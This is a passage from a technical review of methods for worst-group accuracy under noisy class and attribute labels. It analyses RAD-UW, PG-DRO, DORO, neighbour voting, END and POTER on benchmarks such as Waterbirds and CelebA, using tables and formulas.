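where *c* measures how strongly the classifier relies on the spurious attribute and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the features around their mean. With perfect balance *c* is zero. The table applies both formulas to bell-shaped groups with π = 2% and *D* = *A* = 3.

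| Wrong attribute labels | Share of each minority group after balancing | WGA (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 93% |
| 1% | 20% | 92% |
| 5% | 11% | 87% |
| 10% | 7% | 82% |
| 20% | 4% | 74% |
| 50% (same as ERM) | 2% | 65% |

The first few label errors upset the balance most, but accuracy falls more slowly because the classifier learns a good deal from even a modest share of minority examples. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) analyses both kinds of balancing, assuming correct labels and groups with bell-shaped distributions.

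### What happened on real datasets

Stromberg and colleagues then tested the prediction on five datasets. They kept the features of ERM networks and refitted only the last layer on half of each validation set, using the other half for tuning. They flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the attribute labels at random, but only in the half used for refitting. They averaged the results over ten random draws of the noise, with ten training runs for each.

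The table shows worst-group accuracy (WGA) for group upweighting at four noise levels. The last two columns show methods that use no attribute labels in training, so label noise doesn't affect their results. The second column is calculated from the group sizes, except for CivilComments.

| Dataset | Smallest group's share of its class | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | Class upweighting | RAD-UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
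| MultiNLI | 2% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | 6% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 10% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | Roughly balanced | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 81.6% |

Downsampling followed much the same course.

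The decline is faster when the minority is smaller, as the balancing calculation predicts. At 5% noise, only about 30% of the members of MultiNLI's smallest recorded group would actually belong to it, compared with 55% in CelebA and 67% in Colored MNIST. The losses at that noise level are 5.1, 3.6 and 0.6 points, respectively.

The theorem's lower limit, ERM, is too low for CelebA. Even if the attribute labels were pure noise, balancing the recorded groups would still balance the classes. This makes no difference in the theory, where the classes are equally common, but on CelebA class upweighting scores 73.9% and plain last-layer retraining only 44.3%. Noisy gender labels should therefore pull the result down towards 74%, and even at 20% noise group upweighting is almost 5 points above that. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, the two limits are the same, and 15% noise is enough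 to bring the result down to that level.

### Why noise hardly matters on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds validation set has 462 landbirds on each background, with 137 waterbirds on one and 138 on the other. If 10% of the background labels are wrong, about 46 landbirds from each background are recorded under the other. Both recorded groups keep their size, so balancing them changes nothing, and landbirds still appear equally often on land and on water. In the formula, π = 1/4 gives a balanced share of 1/4 at any noise level.

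The flat Waterbirds results don't show that the dataset tolerates bad labels in general. In the training set, only 5% of each bird type appears on the unusual background, so 5% noise would make about half of each recorded minority group wrong. The flat results depend on correct labels used earlier, because building a validation set without the spurious correlation itself requires attribute annotations, as Le and colleagues point out. CivilComments is flat for a similar reason, since its attribute is only mildly imbalanced.

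### What it costs to ignore correct labels

The next table compares RAD-UW with whichever group-based method did better, upweighting or downsampling. The differences are in points of WGA, and a positive number means that using the attribute labels was better.

| Dataset | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | +5.8 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −3.3 | −2.7 |
| CelebA | +2.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −4.7 |
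| Colored MNIST | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Waterbirds | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| CivilComments | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Stromberg and colleagues write in their abstract that their method beats those that rely on annotations when the annotations have as little as 5% noise. At that level, it leads only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it also leads without noise. It takes the lead at 10% noise on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% on Colored MNIST.

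Stromberg and colleagues describe the loss in worst-group accuracy from ignoring correct labels as very small for most datasets. MultiNLI is the exception, where RAD-UW loses 5.8 points, about twice what it gains at 20% noise. If SELF's published score of 72.2% is the label-free result, the loss on MultiNLI is only 2.1 points, but Stromberg and colleagues got 64.0% when they ran SELF's misclassification variant.

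The noise level at which ignoring the labels becomes better is also uncertain on CelebA. With 10% noise, group downsampling scored 83.0% in the main results but 76.4% in a separate test of model averaging, for what appears to be the same procedure. Averaging ten downsampled models gave 87.3% without noise, which would increase the loss from ignoring correct labels to 3.8 points.

### How far the advice carries

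Real attribute errors are seldom symmetric, and their direction matters. Mislabelling blond men as women only removes them from their group, which does little harm, but blond women mislabelled as men can make up much of that group. CelebA's known gender errors are mainly women labelled as men. The audited error rates imply that annotators recorded about 3% of the women as men, which is below the noise level at which RAD-UW began to perform best. The experiment's "no noise" setting already includes these errors because it uses CelebA's labels unchanged.

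Flipping labels at random doesn't test the effect of errors that follow a pattern. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines audits that infer people's race because it wasn't recorded. The errors follow geographic and socioeconomic patterns, and they shrink the measured disparities even when the inferred race is usually right. If CelebA's annotators made most of their errors on women with short hair, a classifier trained on their labels might learn to treat short-haired women as the minority.

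In practice, RAD-UW still needs correct attribute labels for tuning. On CelebA, the tuning half has nearly 10,000 images, including about 91 blond men. Stromberg and colleagues leave open how to tune the method when all the attribute labels are noisy. They also don't compare RAD-UW with other ways to use a correctly labeled set, such as fitting the last layer on part of it or training a network to relabel the rest of the data.

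*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) recommends spending a limited annotation budget mainly on improving the quality of the small group-labelled set. That advice also suits RAD-UW, though the paper's noise tests concern class labels.

Other tests are less consistent about how much noise hurts. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) assigned the wrong group to between 1% and 50% of the training examples, then trained Group DRO, a resampling method and two other methods on four datasets. They saw little change between 1% and 25% noise. The correlation fails for 12.5% of the examples in each class of their data, twice the share in CelebA's blond class. By the balancing formula, each minority group's share should still drop from about 23% to 9% over that range of noise, so accuracy may be less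 sensitive to noise than the drop suggests. But they used only three random seeds, and they focused on gaps across a second attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, so their results aren't directly comparable with WGA on the usual groups.

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) studies how to compress a training set into a few artificial examples. Noisy group labels gave fairer results than no group labels, though the benefit shrank gradually as noise increased. On the face dataset BFFHQ, noise also removed most of the gain in accuracy.

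### PG-DRO: dividing an example between groups

Instead of trusting a label fully or discarding it, a method can allow for the chance that it is wrong. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this for Group DRO. Their method, PG-DRO, gives every example *i* a probability *Q<sub>ig</sub>* of belonging to each group *g* and minimises

$$J(\theta)=\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i}Q_{ig}\,L_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$$

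Here *ñ<sub>g</sub>* is the expected size of the group, and the term with the constant *C* is Group DRO's correction for small groups. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the method is the same as Group DRO.

Suppose an image shows a landbird on a shore, and an attribute classifier gives a 60% probability that the background is water. A hard label would put the image entirely in the group of landbirds on water. PG-DRO gives it a weight of 0.6 in that group and 0.4 in the group of landbirds on land, so one doubtful image has less influence on the smaller group, landbirds on water.

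The classifier learns to predict the attribute by training on a small labelled set. Ghosal and Li compared soft and hard versions of the same kind of predictions. The soft version keeps the probability of each attribute value, while the hard version keeps only the most likely value, so the comparison shows the effect of using the probabilities. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Source of the predictions | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
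|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all validation labels | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Supervised, 5% of the labels | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Semi-supervised, all validation labels | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of the labels | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Zero-shot, no labels for the predictor | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels gained 1 to 3 points in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. With all validation labels, PG-DRO also beat Group DRO with true training labels on MultiNLI (78.9% against 77.5%) and CivilComments (73.6% against 69.1%). Ghosal and Li selected their models by validation WGA, so even the zero-shot version may have used some group labels.

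They also ran an artificial test with 4,000 training points, 95% of which followed the correlation, and an attribute classifier trained on 100 labelled points. The classifier was least certain about minority examples, and converting its predictions to hard labels made some of the uncertain ones wrong. WGA was 82.8% with hard labels and 90.8% with soft ones.

None of these tests starts from wrong human labels, and the method would need more than an error rate to correct them. If 5% of CelebA's gender labels were flipped, 54% of the people recorded as blond men would be men. Giving each of them the same 54% probability of being a man would shrink their weights equally, so women would still make up about half of the group. The probabilities help only if they depend on the image, so that a woman recorded as a man gets a lower probability than an actual man does. That requires an attribute classifier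 trained on reasonably clean labels.

If a small set of clean group labels is available, PG-DRO looks like a strong alternative to ignoring the attribute. It reached 89.4% on CelebA with 988 group-labelled images, about a tenth as many as RAD-UW uses for tuning. RAD-UW reached 83.5%, but part of the difference may come from PG-DRO training the whole network. A fair test would give both methods the same noisy training labels and the same small clean set.

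### Guarding against every plausible grouping

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, aim for a guarantee on the true groups. They minimise the average loss subject to a fairness constraint for each group, for example that its true positive rate is not far below the overall rate. A true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. If a model meets the constraint on the recorded group, it can violate it on the true group by at most

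$$\gamma_j=\mathrm{TV}\big(p_j,\hat p_j\big)$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* and *p̂<sub>j</sub>* are the distributions of the true and the recorded group *j*. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Their first method uses this distance as a safety margin. It requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within γ<sub>j</sub> of the recorded group's distribution, a set that must include the true group's distribution. To set γ<sub>j</sub>, Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most the share of the true group's members with a wrong label, if the noise leaves the group's size unchanged.

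For small groups this condition usually fails. In the CelebA example with 5% noise, only 5% of the blond men have a wrong label, but so many women are mislabeled as men that they make up 46% of the recorded group, and the distance could be as large as 0.46. The guarantee therefore needs a margin of 46 percentage points rather than 5, which makes it nearly useless. The random noise in Wang and colleagues' experiments also changes the group sizes, unless all groups are equally large.

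The second method, soft group assignments, needs a small extra dataset with both true and noisy group labels. It uses this dataset to estimate what share of each recorded group belongs to each true group. It then requires the constraint to hold for every way of dividing the examples that fits these rates. The method allows errors in the group labels to depend on the class and the model's prediction, so it covers some patterned noise.

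Wang and colleagues tested both methods on census and credit records, with 10% to 50% of the group labels wrong. When they treated the noisy group labels as correct, constraint violations on the true groups increased with the noise. Both robust methods met the constraints on average at every noise level, but they made more classification errors, the first generally more than the second. The experiments measured constraint violations, so they don't show how the methods would affect WGA on images.

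A similar guarantee exists for ranking. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares groups by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It uses the same kind of safety margin and estimates its size with a pretrained model that handles both images and text. When up to half of the gender or similar labels in census and deepfake data were flipped, gaps between groups grew under existing fairness methods. The paper's method preserved fairness better on tabular and image data.

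Guessing each person's most likely group gives no such protection. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair across the guessed groups but unfair across the true ones. For example, if neighbourhood is the only clue to a person's group and the minority makes up less than half of every neighbourhood, the best guess is "majority" for everyone. Any model then passes a fairness test based on these guesses, because the test has only one group.

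### Dropping the doubtful labels

A simpler compromise is to remove only the labels that look unreliable. *FairSplit* (2026) compares missing and wrong gender-type labels on a version of CelebA. The method it uses tries to equalize the rates of positive predictions for the two values of a sensitive attribute. ERM left a gap of 52.8 points between the two rates.

| Sensitive labels | Gap in positive predictions |
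|---|---|
| 10% missing | 21.8 points |
| 30% missing | 28.0 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 points |

A wrong attribute label did about as much harm as three missing ones, and when 30% of the labels were wrong, the method no longer helped. Examples without an attribute label still helped the network learn the class. Discarding suspect attribute labels could therefore be worthwhile even if only a third of them were wrong, although a filter that mostly removed labels from minority examples would leave too few labeled minority examples for balancing.

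## Why do wrong class labels break methods that learn from mistakes, and can they be cleaned first?

A method that ignores attribute labels avoids errors in them, but it still depends on class labels. JTT, AFR, SELF and RAD-UW use each class label twice, once to decide whether the first model made a mistake and again to train the final classifier. If the label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as a mistake, and the method gives extra weight to the wrong label.

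### Two opposite uses of the loss

Many methods for noisy labels train mainly on examples with a low loss, whereas methods for group robustness favour those with a high loss. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and memorise mislabelled ones later. An example with a low loss is therefore probably labelled correctly. Co-teaching, a noisy-label method described in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), trains two networks side by side, and each learns from the examples on which the other has a low loss.

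Both rules go wrong when a dataset has small groups as well as wrong labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested the low-loss rule on skin-lesion images. In two of the rarer classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled ones. The rule discarded every correctly labelled image of these classes early in training, and the network's accuracy on them was zero.

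The loss alone can't distinguish hard examples from mislabeled ones. Experiments in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) varied the difficulty of the examples and the noise in their labels separately, and increasing either one raised the loss and lowered the network's confidence. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns of the same problem with EL2N, a score that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label.

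### What 10% of wrong labels does to CelebA

Suppose that a random 10% of the hair-colour labels in CelebA's training set are wrong and every gender label is right. About 16,300 labels are then wrong, in a dataset with 1,387 blond men. The recorded groups would look like this:

| Recorded group | Correct label | Wrong label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 64,466 | 2,288 | 3% |
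| Non-blond men | 60,187 | 139 | 0.2% |
| Blond women | 20,592 | 7,163 | 26% |
| Blond men | 1,248 | 6,687 | 84% |

Non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, so mislabeling the hair color of even 2% of men would mean that about half of those recorded as blond are not. Wrong hair-color labels also do more damage than wrong gender labels, because a blond woman recorded as a man is still a correct example of blond hair.

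Perfect attribute labels don't help much here. If a method gives the four recorded groups equal weight, about 46% of the total weight on men who aren't blond falls on images wrongly labelled "blond", so the correct label has only a slight majority.

Methods that infer the minority group from a model's mistakes do worse. Suppose an idealised identification model classifies every man as non-blond and every woman correctly. With clean labels, its error set would be the 1,387 blond men. With 10% label noise, the error set contains 1,248 correctly labelled blond men and about 16,100 mislabelled images, so blond men make up only 7% of it.

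Upweighting then makes the wrong labels stronger. Consider a majority group that the identification model classifies correctly, with a fraction *e* of its labels wrong. The wrongly labelled examples all land in the error set and count *c* times each. They outweigh the correctly labelled ones as soon as

$$c\,e>1-e,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and about 2.3 at 30%. JTT's best upweighting factor on the original CelebA labels was 50. Past the threshold, the group's training examples carry more total weight for the wrong class than for the right one, and the final model's accuracy on the group can fall far below the 50% of random guessing.

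### Skipping the highest losses

One possible answer is to ignore the examples with the very highest losses and concentrate on those with the next highest. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) applies this to distributionally robust methods such as CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest losses.

Zhai and colleagues first tested whether unusual examples caused the poor and unstable results of these methods on COMPAS, a dataset that records whether defendants reoffended. On the full data, CVaR DRO and a related method had done worse than ERM, and their accuracy had fluctuated during training. The researchers trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples. Both robust methods became stable on the reduced set. The researchers then flipped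 20% of the remaining labels. ERM did only slightly worse, while both robust methods became much worse and unstable again.

DORO drops the fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and applies the robust method to the rest. On CelebA, with group labels on the validation set used for tuning, the worst accuracy over 16 overlapping groups was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR DRO and 72.2% for CVaR DRO with DORO. DORO improved a related robust method by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

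With α fixed at 0.2, the best ε was 0.005, and accuracy on the worst group fell when ε was much larger. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong, which is around 800 images, fewer than the number of blond men. With 10% noise, DORO would have to drop about 16,300 images, probably leaving hardly any blond men with a high loss. Skipping the examples with the highest losses could therefore plausibly work when wrong labels are rarer than the minority, but not when they are many times more common.

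### Why a noise-robust loss doesn't help

Training the identification model with a loss that is robust to wrong labels would still leave mislabelled images in the error set. Even a perfectly robust model predicts "non-blond" for a dark-haired man labelled "blond", and the image enters the error set because the prediction differs from the label. If the model also recognised every blond man, the error set would contain only the 16,300 mislabelled images.

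*Enhancing Robustness of Last Layer Two-Stage Fair Model Corrections* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a version of RAD-UW, called simply RAD in the paper, that uses a noise-robust loss called α-loss. Its WGA on CelebA and Colored MNIST still fell sharply as noise was added. α-loss is the same as the generalised cross-entropy that Learning from Failure uses to make its first model more biased. It serves both purposes because it gives less weight to any example that is hard for the network, whether the label is wrong or the background is unusual.

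A robust loss in the second stage favours the labels that agree with most of the evidence, but upweighting may already have shifted that evidence towards the wrong labels.

### How RAD and SELF fail

Stromberg and colleagues measured how much label noise harms methods that refit only the last layer. They added symmetric noise to the class labels used for refitting, at rates of up to 30%. The network that supplied the features had trained on the original labels, and the held-out data for tuning had no added noise. These conditions favour the methods, because the noise could enter only through the last layer.

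On CelebA, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 83.9% without added label noise to 81.8% with 10% noise and 0% with 20%. At 0%, the classifier got every test image in some group wrong, which fits the reversal that the calculation predicts once the upweighting factor is too high. RAD still flagged some real minority examples at high noise levels, but the number of mislabelled majority examples it flagged grew much faster.

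SELF failed sooner, with its WGA on Waterbirds dropping from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% noise. It fine-tunes the last layer only on the small set of examples it selects, so it doesn't have many correctly labelled examples to dilute the errors. Stromberg and colleagues' earlier work used half of the Waterbirds validation set for refitting, which is about 600 images. About 60 of those would be mislabelled at this noise level, and SELF can select as few as 20 images.

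A clean tuning set can prevent such a collapse if the candidate settings include a mild enough one. Jo and colleagues found this with AFR on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% noise. Large weights on high-loss comments hurt the validation score, so tuning picked nearly uniform weights. That left only class balancing, which provides most of the improvement on CivilComments anyway. On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, the minority groups need the extra weight.

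### A vote among neighbours

A mislabelled majority example and a correctly labelled minority example can have the same loss, but only the minority example shows the features of its labelled class. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a seagull photographed against a desert. The background is unusual, but the bird shares the features of seagulls photographed over the sea. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" has no such features in common with its labelled class.

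Stromberg and colleagues use this difference to repair the labels before RAD or SELF looks for mistakes:

1. Compute the network's features for every example in the data used for refitting.
2. For each example, find the *k* others whose features are closest to its own.
3. Replace the example's class label with the most common label among these neighbours.
4. Repeat the vote for a chosen number of rounds, using the updated labels.
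5. Run RAD or SELF as usual on the corrected labels.

They call the resulting methods kNN-RAD and kNN-SELF, after the *k* nearest neighbours. The vote needs no new network and adds little computing time.

How large *k* should be depends on the noise. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class as the example and their labels are wrong independently of each other, the vote fails only when more than half of them happen to be wrong. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

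| Neighbours | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 16.3% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| 25 | below 0.01% | 0.04% | 1.7% |

With five neighbours, the vote removes nine tenths of the errors at 10% noise but only about half of them at 30%. More neighbours would always be better if they all belonged to the right class. In practice, a larger neighbourhood reaches further and takes in other classes. If a share *s* of the neighbours truly has the example's class and a fraction *p* of labels is wrong, the expected share of votes for the right class is

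$$s(1-p)+(1-s)p=\frac12+(1-2p)\left(s-\frac12\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when *s* is, for any noise level below 50%. Noise narrows the margin without changing which side should win. With *s* = 70% and 30% noise, the expected vote is 58% to 42%, so the vote in a small neighbourhood will often be wrong.

Stromberg and colleagues measured how many labels the vote got right at 20% noise. On CelebA and Waterbirds, whose classes form well-separated clusters in feature space, large neighbourhoods gave high accuracy. On Colored MNIST, larger neighbourhoods lowered accuracy. Each of its classes combines five different digits, so the features form many smaller clusters, and a neighbourhood larger than one digit's cluster can easily include examples of a digit from the other class.

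Small groups also limit how well a neighbour vote can clean labels. Half of CelebA's validation set has about 91 blond men, so a neighbourhood of more than about 180 images can't give a blond man a blond majority unless it also includes blond women. The standard ERM model misclassifies about half of the blond men in the test set, which suggests that many of them lie closer to non-blond men in its feature space. The vote could relabel some of these men as non-blond and so erase the examples that RAD is supposed to find.

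kNN-RAD still performed well at 30% noise, with a WGA of 79.5% on CelebA and 86.9% on Waterbirds. Plain RAD fell to 0% on CelebA at 20% noise. The vote also rescued SELF, but kNN-SELF's results varied a lot between runs, probably because a few remaining label errors matter much more in a small selected set.

### Why the same vote works badly for attributes

Repairing the gender labels as well as the hair-colour labels would make the recorded groups usable again. But Stromberg and colleagues found voting less effective for attributes than for classes, because the features separate attributes less cleanly. The network learned its features to predict the class, so any information about the attribute is a by-product.

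Group sizes make this worse. Suppose the features cluster well by hair colour, so that a blond man's neighbours are mostly blond. A vote among them would correctly label him blond. But women outnumber men among blond people by about 16 to 1, so the same vote would also label him a woman. Even with no label noise, voting would move most blond men into the majority group. It could work for gender only if the features separated blond men from blond women well.

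For class labels, the imbalance can help instead. If the network places a blond man near the many blond women, and not among the dark-haired men, the women's labels support his correct label.

### When the features come from noisy labels too

People with unreliable labels rarely have a network trained on clean ones. Jo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison in October 2026 with label noise throughout the training set, including the labels used to learn the network's features, but kept the validation set clean. The table shows WGA for four methods. The JTT figures come from an earlier study.

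| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| | kNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
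| | kNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |

kNN-RAD is still the best of the four at every noise level above zero. But at 30% noise, it scores 18 points lower on Waterbirds and 9 points lower on CelebA than Stromberg and colleagues reported with features from clean training. A likely reason is that a network that has memorised a wrong label moves the image's features towards the wrong class. Its new neighbours then confirm the error. Stromberg and colleagues had also tried features from noisy training and found that the vote still improved RAD and SELF, especially at high noise levels.

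Group DRO's results support the point about perfect attribute labels. Although the method is given the groups of all the training images, 10% class noise still lowers its scores by 18 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA. Part of the loss may be due to tuning, since Jo and colleagues ran the existing methods with the settings from their original papers, which were chosen without added noise.

JTT's results on CelebA varied widely between runs. At 20% noise, the mean was 24.5% and the standard deviation was 36 points, so some runs probably did well while others failed.

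The vote also depends on errors being scattered. If annotators regularly call dark-blond hair "not blond", an image's neighbours have the same wrong label, so the vote doesn't correct it. In a separate test, Jo and colleagues found that errors concentrated in the minority groups are even harder for kNN-RAD to handle.

### The clean held-out set

Both studies choose the settings on data with clean class labels, because noisy labels would make that choice unreliable. With 10% noise in CelebA's validation set, the group labelled as blond men would contain about 164 blond men and 828 non-blond men. A perfect classifier would score 17% on that group, so tuning by worst-group accuracy would reject it in favour of a model that calls many non-blond men blond.

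But a clean set good enough for tuning is also good enough to train on. If it has attribute labels, which tuning by WGA requires, deep feature reweighting can fit the last layer to it directly, without a vote. Using half of each validation set for such a fit, LaBonte and colleagues scored 5.5 points more on Waterbirds and 7.5 more on CelebA than kNN-RAD did at 30% noise with equally clean features. The comparison slightly favors direct fitting if only that half is clean, because some of it would then be needed for tuning. kNN-RAD would still be most useful when the clean set is too small to fit a last layer but large enough to choose between a few settings, though neither study tested that case.

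## Can small-group examples be told apart from mislabelled ones without using the loss?

A neighbour vote cleans the labels, but the method applied afterwards still searches for mistakes, and it counts any remaining wrong label as a mistake. Other methods replace the loss with a signal that wrong labels affect less. END selects examples that a model is uncertain about. POTER gives more weight to examples that resemble a small set of trusted images.

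### END: uncertainty instead of error

A model's loss on an image depends on the recorded label, but its uncertainty depends only on the image. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

With two classes, entropy peaks at about 0.69, when the model gives each class a probability of 50%. The table shows both measures for four invented cases.

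| Image | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "waterbird" | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Landbird | 2% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Landbird on land | Waterbird (wrong) | 2% | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Landbird on water, model unsure | Landbird | 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Landbird on water, model misled | Landbird | 98% | 3.91 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the bird and background both point to "landbird", so the model confidently predicts that class, contrary to the label. In the third row, they point to different classes, so the prediction is uncertain. Entropy separates these two cases, whereas ranking by loss puts the mislabelled example first. If the model relies almost entirely on the background, as in the last row, its prediction for the minority image is confident but wrong, and entropy fails to identify that image.

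Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, prove that entropy works in a simplified setting. Each example has many independent features with the value +1 or −1, and each feature is somewhat more common in one of two equally frequent classes. A fraction η of the labels, below one half, is flipped at random. A linear model trained on the squared error then gives feature *i* the weight

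$$\beta_i=k\,(1-2\eta)\,\frac{p_i-p_i'}{1-\frac12(2p_i-1)^2-\frac12(2p_i'-1)^2}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>i</sub>′* are the probabilities that the feature is +1 in the two classes, and *k* doesn't depend on the noise. Label noise therefore shrinks all the weights by the same factor. The model becomes less confident about everything, but the order of the examples by entropy stays the same.

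According to the theorem, with enough features, nearly all of the most uncertain examples are among those whose features agree least with their true class. The most uncertain examples are also mislabelled no more often than examples in general. A second theorem shows that among the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss, the share of wrong labels is at least about η/θ, or nearly all if θ is no larger than η. At a noise rate η of 10%, at least about half of the fifth with the highest loss is mislabelled.

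The theorem's setting leaves out much of the original problem. It doesn't distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, so the theorem shows that uncertain examples are atypical, but not that they belong to a minority group. The model's error rate also falls to zero as the number of features grows, so confidently misclassified minority examples are rare, whereas the standard model on CelebA misclassifies about half of the blond men.

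### Training a suitably uncertain network

An ordinary network can memorise wrong labels and is often overconfident. END's identification model has three features to prevent this:

- Its loss is 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the recorded label. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies an example's gradient by 2*p*, so a label that the network finds very unlikely has little influence.
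- A penalty on low entropy discourages extreme probabilities.
- The network is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over many plausible settings of its parameters. Training adds random noise to each update, and END averages the predictions of versions saved along the way.

The first two depend on each other. The loss is, apart from a constant factor, Learning from Failure's generalised cross-entropy with *q* = 1, so it can also make the network more biased. A strongly biased network can be confidently wrong about minority examples, as in the last row of the table, and the penalty counteracts this.

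END then takes the examples with unusually high entropy, adds 100 copies of each on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, and trains a second network in the ordinary way. If wrong labels are no more common among these examples than elsewhere, copying them doesn't make wrong labels a majority, whereas copying JTT's error set can. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the selected images belonged to minority groups, compared with 5% of the training set.

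Oh and colleagues added symmetric noise to the class labels and measured worst-group accuracy (WGA). Jo and colleagues later reused the JTT figures from these experiments.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
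| | SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| | SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

END loses at most 5 points as label noise rises from 0% to 30%. Without added noise, it scores 6 to 7 points lower than SSA, which predicts the spurious attribute from a few labelled examples. Learning from Failure loses little to noise on Waterbirds only because it hardly improves on ERM there. Oh and colleagues chose all the models by validation WGA, so END still needs group labels for tuning.

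An ablation at 30% noise tested END with and without its special loss and its penalty. On Waterbirds, WGA was 71.6% with neither, 57.0% with only the loss, 45.9% with only the penalty and 81.8% with both. Either part alone did worse than ERM, so END seems sensitive to how well the two are balanced. On CelebA, the loss alone already gave 75.7%.

Another test used laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which are naturally noisy. On the Davis dataset, the squared error on the worst group was 0.86 for ordinary training, 1.20 when a second model trained on extra copies of the 500 examples with the highest loss, and 0.79 for END. END's gain over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs.

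### POTER: transport to a trusted set

Jo and colleagues propose POTER, which uses optimal transport to compare the training images with a reference set of validation images whose class and group labels are correct. Optimal transport finds the plan that moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

Suppose the *n* training images of one class each hold an equal share of a pile of sand, and the *m* reference images of that class are holes of equal size. Moving sand from image *i* to hole *j* costs *C<sub>ij</sub>*, the squared distance between their features. The cheapest plan π solves

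$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \pi_{ij}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_i \pi_{ij}=\frac1m$$

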